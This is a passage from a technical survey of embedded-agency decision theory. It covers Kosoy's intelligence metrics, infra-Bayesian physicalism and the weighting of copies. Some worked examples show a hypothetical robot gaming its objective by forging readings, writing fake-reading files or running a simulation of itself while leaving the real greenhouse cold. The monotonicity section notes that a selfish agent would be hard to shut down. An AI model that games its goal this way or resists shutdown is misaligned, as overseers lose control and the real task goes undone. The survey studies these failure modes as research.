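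Dai thinks an agent of the third kind would freeze its current values by becoming an agent of the second kind. A person might instead consider the earlier changes to their values a mistake and undo them. Undoing all of them, back to before the first observation, would leave a person who isn't selfish at all. Dai doesn't know which is right. Armstrong takes the difficulty of defining selfishness as a sign that it isn't a stable concept, and expects agents that can change their definition of it to do so.

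The robot's designer can write only the second design as a closed formula without making the copies care about each other. But a description detailed enough to single out one robot has to mention something its copies lack, such as a serial number or a location. The robot would then value the percepts of whichever machine fits the description, even if the robot itself were a copy somewhere else.

### Preferences or facts

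Christiano and Finney treated the weights of observer-moments as facts about reality, at least at first. Dai came to regard them as a measure of how much an agent cares. He explains this in two posts from 2007, which he later republished in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*.

In Dai's thought experiment, a mad scientist has uploaded you to a computer and throws a ten-sided die. If it lands on 0, he immediately makes 90 copies of you. You then guess whether it landed on 0, and the scientist supports your family if you are right. If you count all instances equally, the probability that you are in a world where the die landed on 0 is 0.91. But Dai would answer "no", because that gets his family support in nine times as many worlds, and the number of copies makes no difference to them.

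This is a good argument for an agent that cares about its family, but it relies on a world utility. Suppose instead that every copy that guesses right sees a film of its happy family, and that u is 1 for seeing the film. Summing over copies, "yes" is then worth 0.1 × 91 = 9.1 and "no" is worth 0.9, so the weights of the copies matter if utility depends on what they see. A commenter also pointed out that 0.91 might be the right probability of finding that the die landed on 0, even though "no" is the right guess for the family's sake.

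Dai's other reasons are stronger, and he later raised them against Kosoy's use of the Solomonoff measure too. Nothing singles out one universal computer as the right one, and every choice of computer gives zero weight to uncomputable worlds. Finney acknowledged this challenge to his view in *Problems with the Universal Distribution* (2005). If the weights only express how much an agent cares, they needn't be objective, because nobody is drawing observer-moments at random.

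The best argument on the other side is that the weights are supposed to explain what we see. Finney wanted a theory that predicts we should find ourselves in situations of high measure. Christiano hoped to derive the probabilities of quantum mechanics from the lengths of programs that locate observers. If this worked, the weights would have passed a test that a mere preference can't pass. He would tentatively reject his theory if it failed, but he hadn't done the calculation. Treating weights as preferences also permits strange agents. A robot could give a weight of 0 to every instance that loses the lottery and then spend all its money on tickets, and no observation would show that it had made a mistake.

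Experience can't easily settle how much copies count, though. On average, 1,000 rounds of the copying lottery produce one win, which 10,000 instances see, and 999 losses, each of which one instance sees. These results fit both weighting every instance equally and weighting every round equally.

In the formula, only the product m(i, w) · u(h_i) affects the robot's choices. Giving each winning copy a weight of 1/10,000 and a utility of 1 leads to the same behavior as giving it a weight of 1 and a utility of 1/10,000. The designer has to set this product before the robot observes anything. Even if the true weights are facts, a UDT agent with a fixed formula won't later correct the weights the designer entered.

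## Kosoy's intelligence metrics with naturalized induction

If utility is summed over instances, the greenhouse robot's designer must decide what counts as an instance and how much weight to give each one. Kosoy's metrics are meant to derive both from a description of the robot's hardware, which the designer needs anyway to program the robot.

### Installing a program as a decision

Kosoy's first post on the subject, *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories*, treats an agent's program as the result of a decision. The decision-maker may be a programmer who loads code into a robot, or natural selection "deciding" on a species' DNA. A program's intelligence is the value of the decision to install it. The metric therefore needs a decision theory, but the two standard ones give bad scores.

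In this post, Kosoy treats the universe as a sequence of states. A tentative model describes how the states change, for example by giving the rules of the computer that runs the agent. In the simplest case, Kosoy takes the Solomonoff measure and discards every program that violates the model before some step t. She calls the result a quasi-Solomonoff distribution. The agent is whatever program the computer holds at step t.

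On the evidential reading, a program's score is the expected utility given that the computer holds that program. Suppose warm and cold climates are equally likely, and that 80% of programmers in warm climates write lazy greenhouse software, while 80% of those in cold climates write careful software. Careful software is slightly better in both climates.

| Program | Utility in a warm climate | Utility in a cold climate | Evidential score | Causal score |
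|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.6 |
| Careful | 1 | 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.7 |

The lazy program gets the higher evidential score only because its presence is a sign of good weather. Joint AIXI makes the same mistake when it presses its button.

The causal reading avoids this. Kosoy imagines a "divine intervention" that puts the program into the computer at step t, whatever happened before. Each climate keeps its probability of 0.5, and the careful program scores higher.

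But the metric now fails on Newcomb's problem. An intervention at step t can't change a box that the predictor filled earlier, so a program that takes both boxes always ranks higher than one that takes a single box. Yet in universes that actually produce two-boxing programs, those programs get only $1,000.

Kosoy's alternative was a version of UDT. She compared two predictors that estimate utility from a complete description of the physics, within the same limited running time. Only one of them is also given the program the computer holds. This information makes no difference with unlimited time, because the other predictor can derive it from the physics, or with no time, because neither predictor can use any information. It changes the estimate most at some running time in between, and Kosoy measured the program's contribution there.

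She doubted that these contributions were comparable between programs, so she defined only the best program. A program is best if, in the sort of universe that gives rise to it, no other program would do better. This definition doesn't score the other programs, and she left open whether a best program exists.

In *Metatickle Intelligence Metrics and Friendly Utility Functions* (2013), she tried a refined form of evidential decision theory, in which an agent first takes account of the inclinations its choice would reveal, so that the choice itself gives it no new information. She returned to UDT in February 2014 with *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT*, the post she sent to Slepnev. She later called this version UIM 1.0.

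### An innate model that may be wrong

UIM 1.0 starts from an innate model, N, which describes the universe as a sequence of numbers Y = y₀, y₁, y₂, … and includes the agent's hardware. For the greenhouse robot, N could describe a universal Turing machine M with a sensory register e. M's tape must follow the rules of a Turing machine, but e may take any value at any step. N could also include a model of the greenhouse, or describe a cellular automaton in which certain cells are the agent.

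The agent can't be certain of N, because then it would have nothing to learn. It can't start with no confidence in N either, because its designer relied on N to program it. Kosoy expresses the degree of confidence by a timescale t, which is roughly how long she expects N to hold. A hypothesis H is a program that computes the states of Y, and it gets the weight

QS(H) = 2^(−L(H)) · (1 − e^(−t(H)/t))

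where L(H) is the length of H in bits, t(H) is the number of steps for which H agrees with N, and the e in the exponential is the usual constant 2.718…. A hypothesis that never breaks N keeps its full Solomonoff weight, and one that breaks it at once gets nothing.

By length alone, a 10-bit hypothesis that fits N for one step is 16 times as probable as a 14-bit hypothesis that fits N forever.

| Timescale t | Factor for the 10-bit hypothesis | More probable hypothesis | Odds |
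|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.632 | 10 bits | 10 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.095 | 10 bits | 1.5 to 1 |
| 100 | 0.00995 | 14 bits | 6 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 14 bits | 63 to 1 |

The hypotheses are equally probable at t ≈ 15.5. When t(H) is much smaller than t, the factor is close to t(H)/t, so fitting N for one step out of 100 costs as much as log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 extra bits. (The first post would have excluded the 10-bit hypothesis altogether at t = 100.)

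A commenter worried that a very simple hypothesis, such as a universe that just counts 1, 2, 3, 4, could dominate the true hypothesis indefinitely if it fits N for one step. Kosoy replied that data can still eliminate short hypotheses, and that t has to be large enough to suppress those that soon break N. She conjectured a critical value t\*, below which an agent can't trust its own mind enough to learn anything, and above which each thing it learns helps it learn more. She expected a program's intelligence score to change abruptly at t\*, but didn't prove this or estimate t\*.

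The same commenter pointed out that N might describe the world in terms of classical particles. Quantum mechanics uses a completely different format, so it would seem to disagree with N from the start and get a weight of 0. Kosoy answered that Y is a projection of the universe onto the terms of N, not the whole universe. A successful H would combine quantum mechanics with an account of how classical objects emerge from it, and could agree with N for a long time. The length of H therefore includes both the physics and the bridge, so a world like Bensinger's apricot gets very little weight.

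### Probabilities for logical facts

Each H is a program, so logic alone determines which code ends up in the robot and how much utility results. Asking what would happen if H loaded different code is like asking what would happen if a calculation had a different answer. Kosoy handles such questions with a method Benja Fallenstein proposed earlier.

For a formal system F, such as the usual axioms of arithmetic, a random process tosses a fair coin for every statement to decide whether it is true or false. If the results contain a contradiction of length n or less, the process tosses all the coins again. P_n(s) is the probability that statement s is true when the tossing stops. Kosoy calls n the depth of analysis.

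Consider only the statements a, "H loads the careful program", and b, "the greenhouse gets warm". Suppose F has a short proof that a implies b and no short proof about either statement alone. Of the four possible results, the one with a true and b false contains a short contradiction. The other three are equally likely, so P(a) = 1/3 and P(b) = 2/3. The probability of b given a is 1.

Utility lies between 0 and 1, so Kosoy writes it in binary and estimates each digit separately. If U is 1/3, its binary form is 0.010101…. Before any digit has a short enough proof, each has a probability of about 1/2 of being 1, so the estimate is 0.5. As the first three digits are proved in turn, the estimate becomes 0.25, then 0.375, then 0.3125.

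Kosoy values an action by assuming that the agent's algorithm produces it, then taking the expected utility at the greatest depth at which F can't refute this assumption. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem, the proofs connecting each choice with its payoff are 200 symbols long, and the shortest proof that the agent doesn't take both boxes is 5,000 symbols long. At depths from 200 to 4,999, F can connect taking both boxes with 1,000 dollars but can't rule it out. The metric therefore correctly assigns 1,000 to taking both boxes and 1,000,000 to taking one.

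No depth refutes the action that the algorithm actually produces, so that action's value is a limit as the depth goes to infinity, whereas every alternative gets a finite depth. A commenter asked whether stopping just short of a refutation might cause new problems. Kosoy could say only that this approach gives the right answers in simple examples.

Nobody in the discussion knew whether P_n(s) approaches a limit if F can neither prove nor refute s. The commenter argued that it doesn't. However large n is, there are statements y that haven't yet appeared in any contradiction. If s is false, y and "y implies s" can't both be true. Excluding this combination removes 1/8 of the results, all with s false. A probability of 1/2 for s would then jump to 4/7, or about 0.57, and such jumps can happen repeatedly.

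Kosoy replied that if no axiom mentions s, everything that is true of s is also true of "not s", so the probability should stay at about 1/2. In the example, y, "y implies not s" and s also can't all be true. Excluding that combination as well brings the probability back to exactly 1/2. This answers the argument when no axiom mentions the statement, but doesn't establish convergence for other undecidable statements.

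Another commenter described a different procedure that is certain to converge. It goes through the statements in order, tosses a coin for each, and resolves every contradiction by reversing the latest statement involved. Kosoy thought she didn't need it, because convergence isn't an issue for computable utility functions, whose digits F can decide. Convergence would matter for a goal such as "press the button eventually", since F may be unable to decide whether a given program ever presses it.

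Self-trust is also a problem. F can't prove that everything it proves is true, so an agent that reasons in F may be unable to rely on the full strength of F or show that a successor using F is safe. Kosoy agreed that her metric inherits this problem through the choice of F.

### The value of a program

The final formula needs a rule Q that reads the agent's program from Y, for instance from the machine's tape at step 0, and a utility function U that gives every Y a number between 0 and 1. The intelligence of a program Q₀ is

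I(Q₀) = Σ over H of QS(H) · E_max[U(Y(H)) | Q(Y(H)) = Q₀]

with the weights rescaled so that they add up to 1. Y(H) is the universe that H computes, and E_max is the expected utility at the greatest depth that F allows. In words, take each hypothesis about the universe, suppose that it loads Q₀ into the robot, estimate the utility that follows, and average the results.

This avoids both earlier mistakes. The weights QS(H) don't depend on Q₀, so installing lazy software is no evidence of a warm climate, and the programs score 0.6 and 0.7, as they did on the causal reading. But in a universe with a predictor, supposing that H loads a program that takes one box also implies that the predictor foresaw that choice and filled the box.

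The robot's computations are events in Y, so slow thinking uses up time and can have side effects such as heat. AIXI has a compact definition partly because it ignores the time and side effects of thinking. Kosoy saw no similarly compact definition for the program with the highest I. Among the finitely many programs of a given length, at least one must have the highest score, but this doesn't provide a way to find it, and the metric is uncomputable.

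Kosoy described the metric as the value of a decision about "what should I program into my robot?" If N is detailed enough to include the programmer, the metric literally measures that value.

### UDT-AIXI with labelled registers

Slepnev wanted a UDT-like agent with a utility function over its perceptions, and UIM 1.0 lets a designer write one down. Every Y comes in the format of N, and N has a register called e. Let h(Y) be the sequence of values in e, together with the machine's outputs if the designer wants them, and set

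U(Y) = u(h(Y))

where u is any computable observation utility. This is a closed formula, because Y is a mathematical object that H computes.

Each Y contains a single machine M, so copies of the robot don't make the history ambiguous. If a world contains two copies, M is the first copy in one hypothesis and the second in another. Suppose the robot's heater works, its copy's heater is broken, and locating the copy takes 3 more bits. The robot's warm history then gets a weight of 8/9 and the copy's cold one 1/9. The metric still accounts for how each copy affects the other, since supposing that one runs Q₀ implies that the other does too. But the weights come from the lengths of decoders, as in UDASSA, and have the same oddities. Kosoy said that such probabilities probably depend strongly on N and don't provide an elegant general law for cases with copies.

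N also prevents one kind of forgery. The robot stores its records on the machine's tape, but U depends on the register, so writing "20°" on the tape doesn't increase U as long as N describes the hardware correctly. The robot can still put the thermometer in a cup of warm water, because N allows e to take any value. To discourage this, the designer can make u also depend on the robot's outputs, as in the Cartesian case.

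Death is harder to handle because if an anvil can destroy M, the register has no well-defined contents afterwards. The designer therefore has to let N include destruction and choose a utility for it. Leaving destruction out produces what Kosoy calls a weak anvil problem. The agent can discover that it is mortal, but its preferences don't cover death, and it might conclude that a "ghost" of its machine will go on behaving in some random way.

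All of this depends on giving N a special role in the prior. The agent starts out biased towards universes that contain its hardware, as if it had already watched that hardware work for about t steps. In a comment under *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories*, Kosoy described her earlier distribution the same way, as a Solomonoff prior updated on a period of observation. She called UIM 1.0 "partially updated" and suggested keeping the update as small as possible by setting t to the critical value t\*.

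A purist about UDT would object that a simple N makes the robot choose wrongly in a version of counterfactual mugging where Omega tosses the coin before anyone builds the robot. After tails, the owner builds it and Omega asks it to pay. After heads, nobody builds it, but the owner gets the prize if the robot would have paid. A robot that cares about its owner's money should pay. But the world after heads is inconsistent with a simple N from the start and gets a weight of 0, so the robot refuses. Kosoy thought it might be possible to construct an N in which the agent may or may not exist.

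This is a smaller loss for a robot that cares only about its percepts, because a weight of 0 removes the need to choose a utility for a world in which the robot has no percepts.

Kosoy's claim therefore holds as a claim about what her formalism can define. Under UIM 1.0's measure, a program can be the best at securing certain percepts even though the machine that receives them is part of the world. Slepnev had said that someone would have to supply a mathematical model of how agents get their perceptions. N is such a model, and the designer supplies it by labelling a register in advance. UIM 1.0 lets the agent doubt this model but doesn't derive the label from the physics. The agent is also only partly updateless, so it does not fully meet Slepnev's request.

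### Kosoy's objections to UIM 1.0

On 8 March 2014, within a week of replying to Slepnev, Kosoy published a replacement called UIM 2.0. She gave these reasons for abandoning the earlier version:

- The results depend on t, and the right value of t is hard to determine.
- UDT says that an agent shouldn't update at all, and favoring N is an update.
- The metric has trouble with counterfactual mugging when the agent doesn't exist in the other universe. The same goes for acausal trade, in which agents cooperate by predicting each other without any contact.
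- If the agent discovers even a small violation of N at a very early time, it loses all reason to trust its own mind. It is then in the position of a Boltzmann brain, whose memories are probably accidents.
- A very detailed N makes such a discovery more likely. Suppose N describes a human brain down to its elementary particles. An agent that found out it was a simulation accurate only to the level of molecules would have to stop trusting its mind.

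The loss of trust follows from the weights. In the earlier example with t = 100, the 14-bit hypothesis that always fits N was favored 6 to 1. If the machine in that hypothesis instead breaks one trivial rule after the first step and works perfectly from then on, t(H) is 1 for both hypotheses. Their factors are then equal, and the shorter hypothesis is favored 16 to 1 whatever t is. The factor counts only the steps before the first violation, not how well the machine works afterwards, so it no longer counts against a hypothesis in which the machine fails completely.

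### An ideal universe and a physical one

UIM 1.0 uses a single hypothesis H for the process that produces the program and for the world where the program runs. UIM 2.0 splits it in two. An ideal universe X contains a perfect copy of the hardware, which always obeys N and which no anvil can touch. A physical universe Y may contain many imperfect copies, or none. The intelligence of a program q is

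I_U(q) = E_T[ E_D[ E_L[U(Y(D)) | Q(X(T)) = q] ] | N ]

The symbols have the following meanings:

- T is a random program that computes X. It comes from the Solomonoff measure, restricted to programs whose output obeys N.
- D is a random program that computes Y. It comes from the Solomonoff measure without any restriction.
- Q(X(T)) is the code that the machine in the ideal universe holds at the start.
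- E_L is an expectation over logical uncertainty, given that T loads q.
- U(Y(D)) is the utility of the physical universe.

X and Y are connected only by logic, like a calculator in London and one in Tokyo doing the same sum, and nothing in X causes anything in Y. If T is a simplified model of how an engineer comes to write the robot's code, and an engineer in Y goes through nearly the same process, then supposing that T loads q implies that the physical robot runs q or something close to it.

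Suppose T is such a model and only two physical universes are possible. With probability 0.6, Y contains the engineer and the robot, and careful code yields a utility of 0.8 and lazy code 0.5. With probability 0.4, Y contains nothing like them, and the utility is 0.3 whichever code T loads. Careful code scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, and lazy code scores 0.42. The second universe keeps its full weight but doesn't affect the ranking, as is usual in UDT. An anvil that crushes the physical robot lowers U(Y).

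Most ideal processes will resemble nothing in Y. If only a thousandth of them by weight resemble something in Y, and the rest add the same amount to every program's score, the difference between the programs shrinks from 0.18 to 0.00018 and the ranking stays the same. But the metric depends on these resemblances, and Kosoy gave no way to calculate how strong they are in a universe like ours.

The logical probabilities in UIM 2.0 come from a model Slepnev had described. The model estimates a digit of U by generating proofs from random bits and keeping only those that prove either "if T loads q, the digit is 1" or "if T loads q, the digit is 0". The probability that the digit is 1 is the share of kept proofs that prove the first statement. When T doesn't load q, F can prove both statements by refuting the premise, which is the old problem of spurious proofs, but shorter proofs are more likely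 to be generated. If a direct proof of the first statement takes 20 bits and a proof by refutation takes 30 bits for either statement, the probability is 0.999. If refuting the premise takes only 21 bits, it falls to 0.75. The method therefore works best when it is hard to work out what T loads. This may be a weakness, since very simple processes have the most weight and some of them may be easy to work out.

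Kosoy soon found that the metric depended too strongly on the choice of universal computer for the Solomonoff measure. She had thought this choice harmless in her first version, because a long period of agreement with a detailed model leaves only complex hypotheses, for which the choice of computer matters less. The unrestricted measure over Y lacks that protection. *Agents with Cartesian childhood and Physicalist adulthood* addresses the problem with an agent that begins as Cartesian and later becomes physicalist. Kosoy thought the idea also offered insight into how people should develop a "seed AI", an early system that goes on to improve itself.

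### Utility without N's vocabulary

UIM 2.0 doesn't need t, and it never discards a physical universe. But it makes a utility function over observations harder to write. N now describes only X, so Y can be any sequence of numbers, and nothing in Y is labelled as a register. Kosoy accepted that utility functions could no longer be written in terms of N. U must again assign a number to every possible universe.

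She outlined the method that she later developed for the glider maximizer in *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*. For the greenhouse robot, the method would decode each Y as a history of M and its register, add up the moments when the register reads 20, and score any violations of the machine's rules separately. A real robot would count for the same reason that a Game of Life running on somebody's computer counts.

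This function is defined everywhere, but it isn't about the robot's own percepts. A file that lists the states of an imaginary machine, with 20 in its register at every step, decodes just as well. If the file is as easy to locate as the robot, the robot could gain more by filling disks with such files than by heating the greenhouse.

The designer could use a different utility function for each program q, counting only machines that run q. This would exclude an imaginary machine in a file, which doesn't run anything. But the designer would then have to define what it means for part of a universe to run q, and UIM 1.0 was attractive because N made such a definition unnecessary.

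### Reading the utility from storage

Kosoy also wanted to measure intelligence without choosing a utility function first. One reason is that for some utility functions, the best agent is extremely simple, which she called the degeneracy problem in *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories*. For example, if utility is 1 as long as a robot never moves, a robot with a dead battery is optimal, though few people would call it intelligent.

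Kosoy's solution is to connect M to a storage device E that initially contains a program u, which computes a utility function. N doesn't specify u. In UIM 1.0, this is a particular choice of N and U, with U defined as whatever function E contains at step 0. A good program therefore has to read its goal from E and then pursue it.

Suppose E specifies a greenhouse at 20 degrees with probability 8/9 and one at 5 degrees with probability 1/9. A program that ignores E and always heats to 20 scores 0.89. A program that reads E first scores 0.95 if the time spent reading limits it to 0.95 of the maximum in both cases. Averaging over utility functions in this way reduces the degeneracy problem but doesn't remove it. A utility function that rewards doing nothing takes few bits to write, so it gets a substantial weight, and a dead battery gets a substantial score because it does nothing.

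In UIM 1.0, the stored program can be an observation utility. Y includes the storage device and the register, so u can refer to e by name. Two robots with identical code could value their readings differently because their storage differs.

In UIM 2.0 the formula becomes

I(q) = E_T[ E_D[ E_L[u(Y(D)) | Q(X(T)) = q] ] | N ]

where u comes from the storage device in the ideal universe X, but its input is the physical universe Y. Kosoy calls the result a "proto-agent" because only after reading u does a physical robot know which other robots count as the same agent. This does give the robot a way to tell itself apart from some of its copies. If the storage of one robot contains "maximize the readings of robot 17" and that of another contains "maximize the readings of robot 18", they can run the same program and still be selfish in the ordinary sense.

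But u still has to find robot 17 in Y and work out which events there are its readings. The storage device labels the agent's preferences and leaves its percepts unlabelled. A designer might try to get around this by letting u read the register in X, where N does label it. The physical universe then drops out of the formula. What remains is

I(q) = E_T[ E_L[u(h(X(T))) | Q(X(T)) = q] | N ]

which averages an observation utility over simple universes whose machine nothing can break. The program has to run on a real kind of computer, with limited speed, but in every other respect this is a Cartesian measure like Legg and Hutter's. A robot that scored well on it would have no reason to avoid an anvil.

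## Two later proposals: infra-Bayesian physicalism and utilities over propositions

UIM 2.0 did not define what it means for part of a universe to run a given program. Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed a definition in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021). Using this definition, a designer can restate "the robot observes 20 degrees" as "the universe runs the robot's program on the input 20 degrees", which mentions no sensor, register or memory cell.

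Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, had made a different proposal the year before. He argued that an embedded agent can assign value directly to propositions, including propositions about what it sees, and doesn't need a utility function over complete worlds.

### Beliefs about physics and about programs

Kosoy and Appel had earlier developed infra-Bayesianism, in which an agent uses a convex set of probability distributions instead of the single distribution an ordinary Bayesian agent uses. A set is convex if every mixture of two members is also a member. The agent judges each policy by the distribution in the set under which that policy does worst.

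Kosoy explained the benefit to Filan with a sequence of bits. Suppose the even bits follow a pattern that the agent could learn, but the odd bits match none of its hypotheses. A Bayesian agent's wrong assumptions about the odd bits can stop it from learning the pattern in the even bits. An infra-Bayesian agent can make no assumptions about the odd bits, a stance called Knightian uncertainty. Embedded agents need this option because none of their hypotheses can describe the whole world.

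In infra-Bayesian physicalism, each hypothesis covers two things at once:

- **Physical states.** Φ is the set of possible states or histories of the universe. One hypothesis may describe them in terms of atoms and another in terms of quantum fields.
- **Outputs of programs.** Γ is the set of "computational universes". Each of them assigns an output to every program under consideration, and most of them get some outputs wrong.

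A hypothesis Θ is a convex set of distributions over pairs (y, x), with y from Γ and x from Φ. It has to connect y and x. For example, someone who types a long multiplication into a calculator doesn't know the answer or what the screen will show, but does know that the two will match.

### When a universe runs a program

Kosoy's informal criterion is that a universe runs a program if the universe would look different had the program produced a different output. The smallest example has one physical bit, such as a light that is off (0) or on (1), and one program that outputs 0 or 1. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about the program's output.

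To state the criterion formally, Kosoy and Appel add a third entry, α, to each pair. It is the set of computational universes that the physical facts leave open. If α = {0, 1}, nothing physical depends on the output, so the universe doesn't run the program. If α contains only the actual output, it does. The "bridge transform" of Θ is the set of all distributions over triples (y, α, x) that meet these conditions:

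1. The actual output y always belongs to α.
2. Take any rule s that replaces outputs with outputs. Apply s to y, delete every case where the new output isn't in α, and then ignore α. What is left must belong to Θ.

(Deleting cases can leave probabilities that add up to less than 1. Kosoy and Appel allow this, and their sets contain every scaled-down version of their members.)

Suppose the light always shows the program's output. We test the triple (0, {0, 1}, 0) by changing the output from 0 to 1. Since 1 is in α, the case survives, and the result is an output of 1 with the light off. Θ excludes this result, so the triple fails. The triple (0, {0}, 0) passes because changing the output to 1 deletes the case. On this hypothesis, then, the universe certainly runs the program.

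Now suppose the light is always off. The triple (0, {0, 1}, 0) passes, because an output of 1 with the light off is also possible. But (0, {0}, 0) still passes. The bridge transform is therefore consistent with the universe not running the program, but never establishes this.

When the light depends on the output only some of the time, the highest probability that the universe doesn't run the program is

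1 − d

where d is the total variation distance between the physical distributions for the two outputs. For a single light, d is the difference between the two probabilities that it is on.

| Hypothesis | Chance of light if output is 0 | Chance of light if output is 1 | Highest probability that the program doesn't run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The light shows the output | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The light is unrelated | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
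| The light is a noisy display | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The noisy display behaves as if it showed the output 60% of the time and ignored it the other 40%. When it ignores the output, the light is on 75% of the time. The probability that the light is on is therefore 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 if the output is 0, and 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 if the output is 1.

The test needs Knightian uncertainty. Suppose Θ contained only one distribution (and its scaled-down versions), with the light always off and each output at probability 0.5. If α were {0, 1} throughout, the rule "replace every output with 0" would raise the probability of output 0 to 1, which Θ doesn't allow. The universe would count as running the program even though the light doesn't depend on it. Something similar happens if the agent already knows the output. In Kosoy's example, the answer to "is the universe running 2+2?" is always yes.

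Which programs run therefore seems to depend on what the agent knows. Kosoy and Appel reply that the agent is part of the universe, so a fact it has learned has left a physical trace. They think this may make it an objective matter which programs run, but they leave the question open.

The order in which hypotheses are transformed and mixed also matters. Suppose the light shows the program's output under one hypothesis and the opposite under another. The universe runs the program in both cases, but a fifty-fifty mixture of the hypotheses makes the light equally likely to be on for either output, so the connection between the light and the output disappears. Kosoy and Appel avoid this by transforming each hypothesis separately and then mixing the results.

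### Observations as runs of the agent's own program

Let G be the agent's program, which takes a history and returns an action. The agent has had the history h if the universe runs G on h. In an example Kosoy gave Filan, an agent wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. It compares what the world would be like if its program, given a red room as input, raised the left arm or the right arm. If the two worlds differ, the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room.

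This removes the separate bridge hypothesis. The physical part of Θ can be ordinary physics, with no clause about cameras, and the agent finds itself by looking for its source code. (A program can obtain its own source code by a standard trick called quining.) Only the input to Emmy's program matters, so nobody has to decide whether her percept is the light on her lens or the number in her memory.

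The agent still has to learn how physics and programs are connected, and its prior includes many possible connections. But it has much less reason to expect that physics will change when someone covers the camera. Kosoy and Appel estimate that such a hypothesis takes about as many extra bits to describe as the agent's source code contains. They also expect some protection against a hypothetical superintelligence that simulates the agent to manipulate it. A Cartesian agent may find the simulation far more probable than the real world, because the simulator can give it a simpler bridge. Bridges add no bits to a physicalist agent's hypotheses, so the simulation loses that advantage, though the attack is still possible.

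In infra-Bayesian physicalism, the number of copies with the same history makes no difference. Kosoy told Filan that this number isn't well defined. If two servers in different rooms count as two copies, she asked, does one computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors also count as two? Under UDASSA, such questions have to be settled by program lengths, but in infra-Bayesian physicalism it only matters whether the universe runs G on h. A robot that wins the copying lottery and becomes 10,000 identical winners has had one winning history, so before the draw it would pay at most 0.001 for the contract that pays winners.

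### A loss function and a measure of intelligence

Kosoy and Appel use losses instead of utilities, so lower numbers are better. A physicalist loss function takes a pair (y, α), which specifies what programs output and which of those outputs the physical world settles. The function never refers to Φ, so the agent can replace atoms with quantum fields without redefining its goal. It can also express goals about things other than observations. An agent that wants diamonds would care about programs that simulate a physics in which the word "diamond" has a meaning. It would have to value a simulated diamond as much as any other, because the theory doesn't distinguish between them.

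For a selfish agent, Kosoy and Appel start from an ordinary loss L on complete histories and convert it as follows:

L_phys(y, α) = min over experienced histories h, max over complete histories d that extend h, of L(d)

A history is experienced if the universe runs G at every point along it and the actions in it are the ones G actually chooses. If one copy of G survives to the end with a loss of 0.3 and an anvil crushes another halfway through, the crushed copy gets the loss of its worst possible continuation, say 1. The overall loss is 0.3, because only the copy with the lowest loss counts.

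To evaluate a policy, the agent keeps the members of the transformed set in which G follows that policy, and takes the highest expected loss among them. G has to follow the policy only on histories where the universe has also run G at every earlier point. Otherwise, the agent would have to take into account simulations that start with invented memories, so it could never trust its memory and therefore could never learn. Kosoy and Appel call this part of the definition tentative.

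The intelligence of G is

g(G) = −log (probability that a policy drawn at random does at least as well as G)

where the random policies come from a fixed baseline distribution, preferably one that favors simple policies. If one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well as G, then g is 10 bits. With the selfish loss, this is a measure of intelligence over an embedded agent's own observations, and it needs no labelled channel. There is no physicalist AIXI, because g can't be infinite, but Kosoy and Appel expect that some agents have arbitrarily high finite scores.

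They also prove that every policy has the same expected loss in this theory as in the Cartesian one if the hypothesis describes an ordinary environment with an input and an output channel, and the world runs G only on histories that really happen. The theories differ when Omega simulates the agent, because a selfish physicalist counts the simulation as something it experiences.

### Forgery again

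Kosoy and Appel's definition of experienced histories applies to the greenhouse robot that wrote "repair, 20°" into its memory, though the example isn't theirs. The robot's program chose to forge, so no experienced history begins with "repair", and the forged record is worthless. A designer can therefore let L depend on actions as well as readings, as in the Cartesian case, without worrying about false records of what the robot did.

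But the robot can still simulate a copy of itself whose heater works. Suppose the robot first checks the real heater. If it works, the robot waits and reads 20° all day, for a loss of 0. If it is broken, a repair succeeds with probability 0.8 and failure has a loss of 1, so the expected loss is 0.2. The robot could instead run its own program on the inputs "the heater works" and "20°" until the end of the simulated day. Its program would wait in that situation, so the universe would contain an experienced history with a loss of 0. Only the copy with the lowest loss counts, so the robot runs the simulation and leaves the real greenhouse cold.

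### The monotonicity principle

The rule about the best-off copy follows from a more general requirement that L(y, α) never decreases as α grows. Kosoy and Appel impose this requirement because if a triple passes, so does the same triple with a smaller α, in which the universe settles more facts about programs. In Kosoy's words, "the more computations the universe runs, the better."

She illustrated this in the comments with an agent whose only possible experiences are a red room and a green room. Having neither experience must be the worst case and having both must be the best. The table uses made-up numbers to show one loss function that meets the condition and one that doesn't.

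| Experiences | Allowed loss | Forbidden loss | How the agent treats the forbidden loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Red only | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Green only | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A designer who enters the forbidden losses wants the agent to prefer not existing to being in the red room. The agent can't act on this preference, because it always plans for the worst case and can't rule out that the universe runs its program on the red input, even if it sees no sign of this. So it replaces each loss with the highest loss in any situation where the universe runs at least the same computations. It is then indifferent between being in the red room and not existing.

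Kosoy defended the asymmetry to Filan by pointing out that any description of the universe might leave out finer detail. There might be structures below the level of quantum fields that encode suffering humans, and no observation could rule them out.

The principle has strange consequences. For a selfish agent, death is the worst possible outcome and another copy never does harm, which makes such an agent hard to shut down. For an agent that cares about the world, the destruction of everything is the worst outcome, and adding a separate world can't make things worse, however miserable its inhabitants. People can easily imagine lives and worlds that they would consider worse than nothing, so the theory doesn't seem to describe human preferences. Kosoy and Appel considered these replies, roughly from most to least plausible:

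- Perfect physicalists must obey the principle, but humans aren't perfect physicalists. Evolution had no need to make them so.
- Something is wrong with the formalism. An easy fix would keep only the triples in which the universe runs as little as possible, but they expected this to damage the agent's ability to learn.
- No agent can be certain what follows death. A person who prefers death to suffering may give some probability to an afterlife, so death needn't rank as the worst case.
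- The principle is right, and people should accept its consequences.

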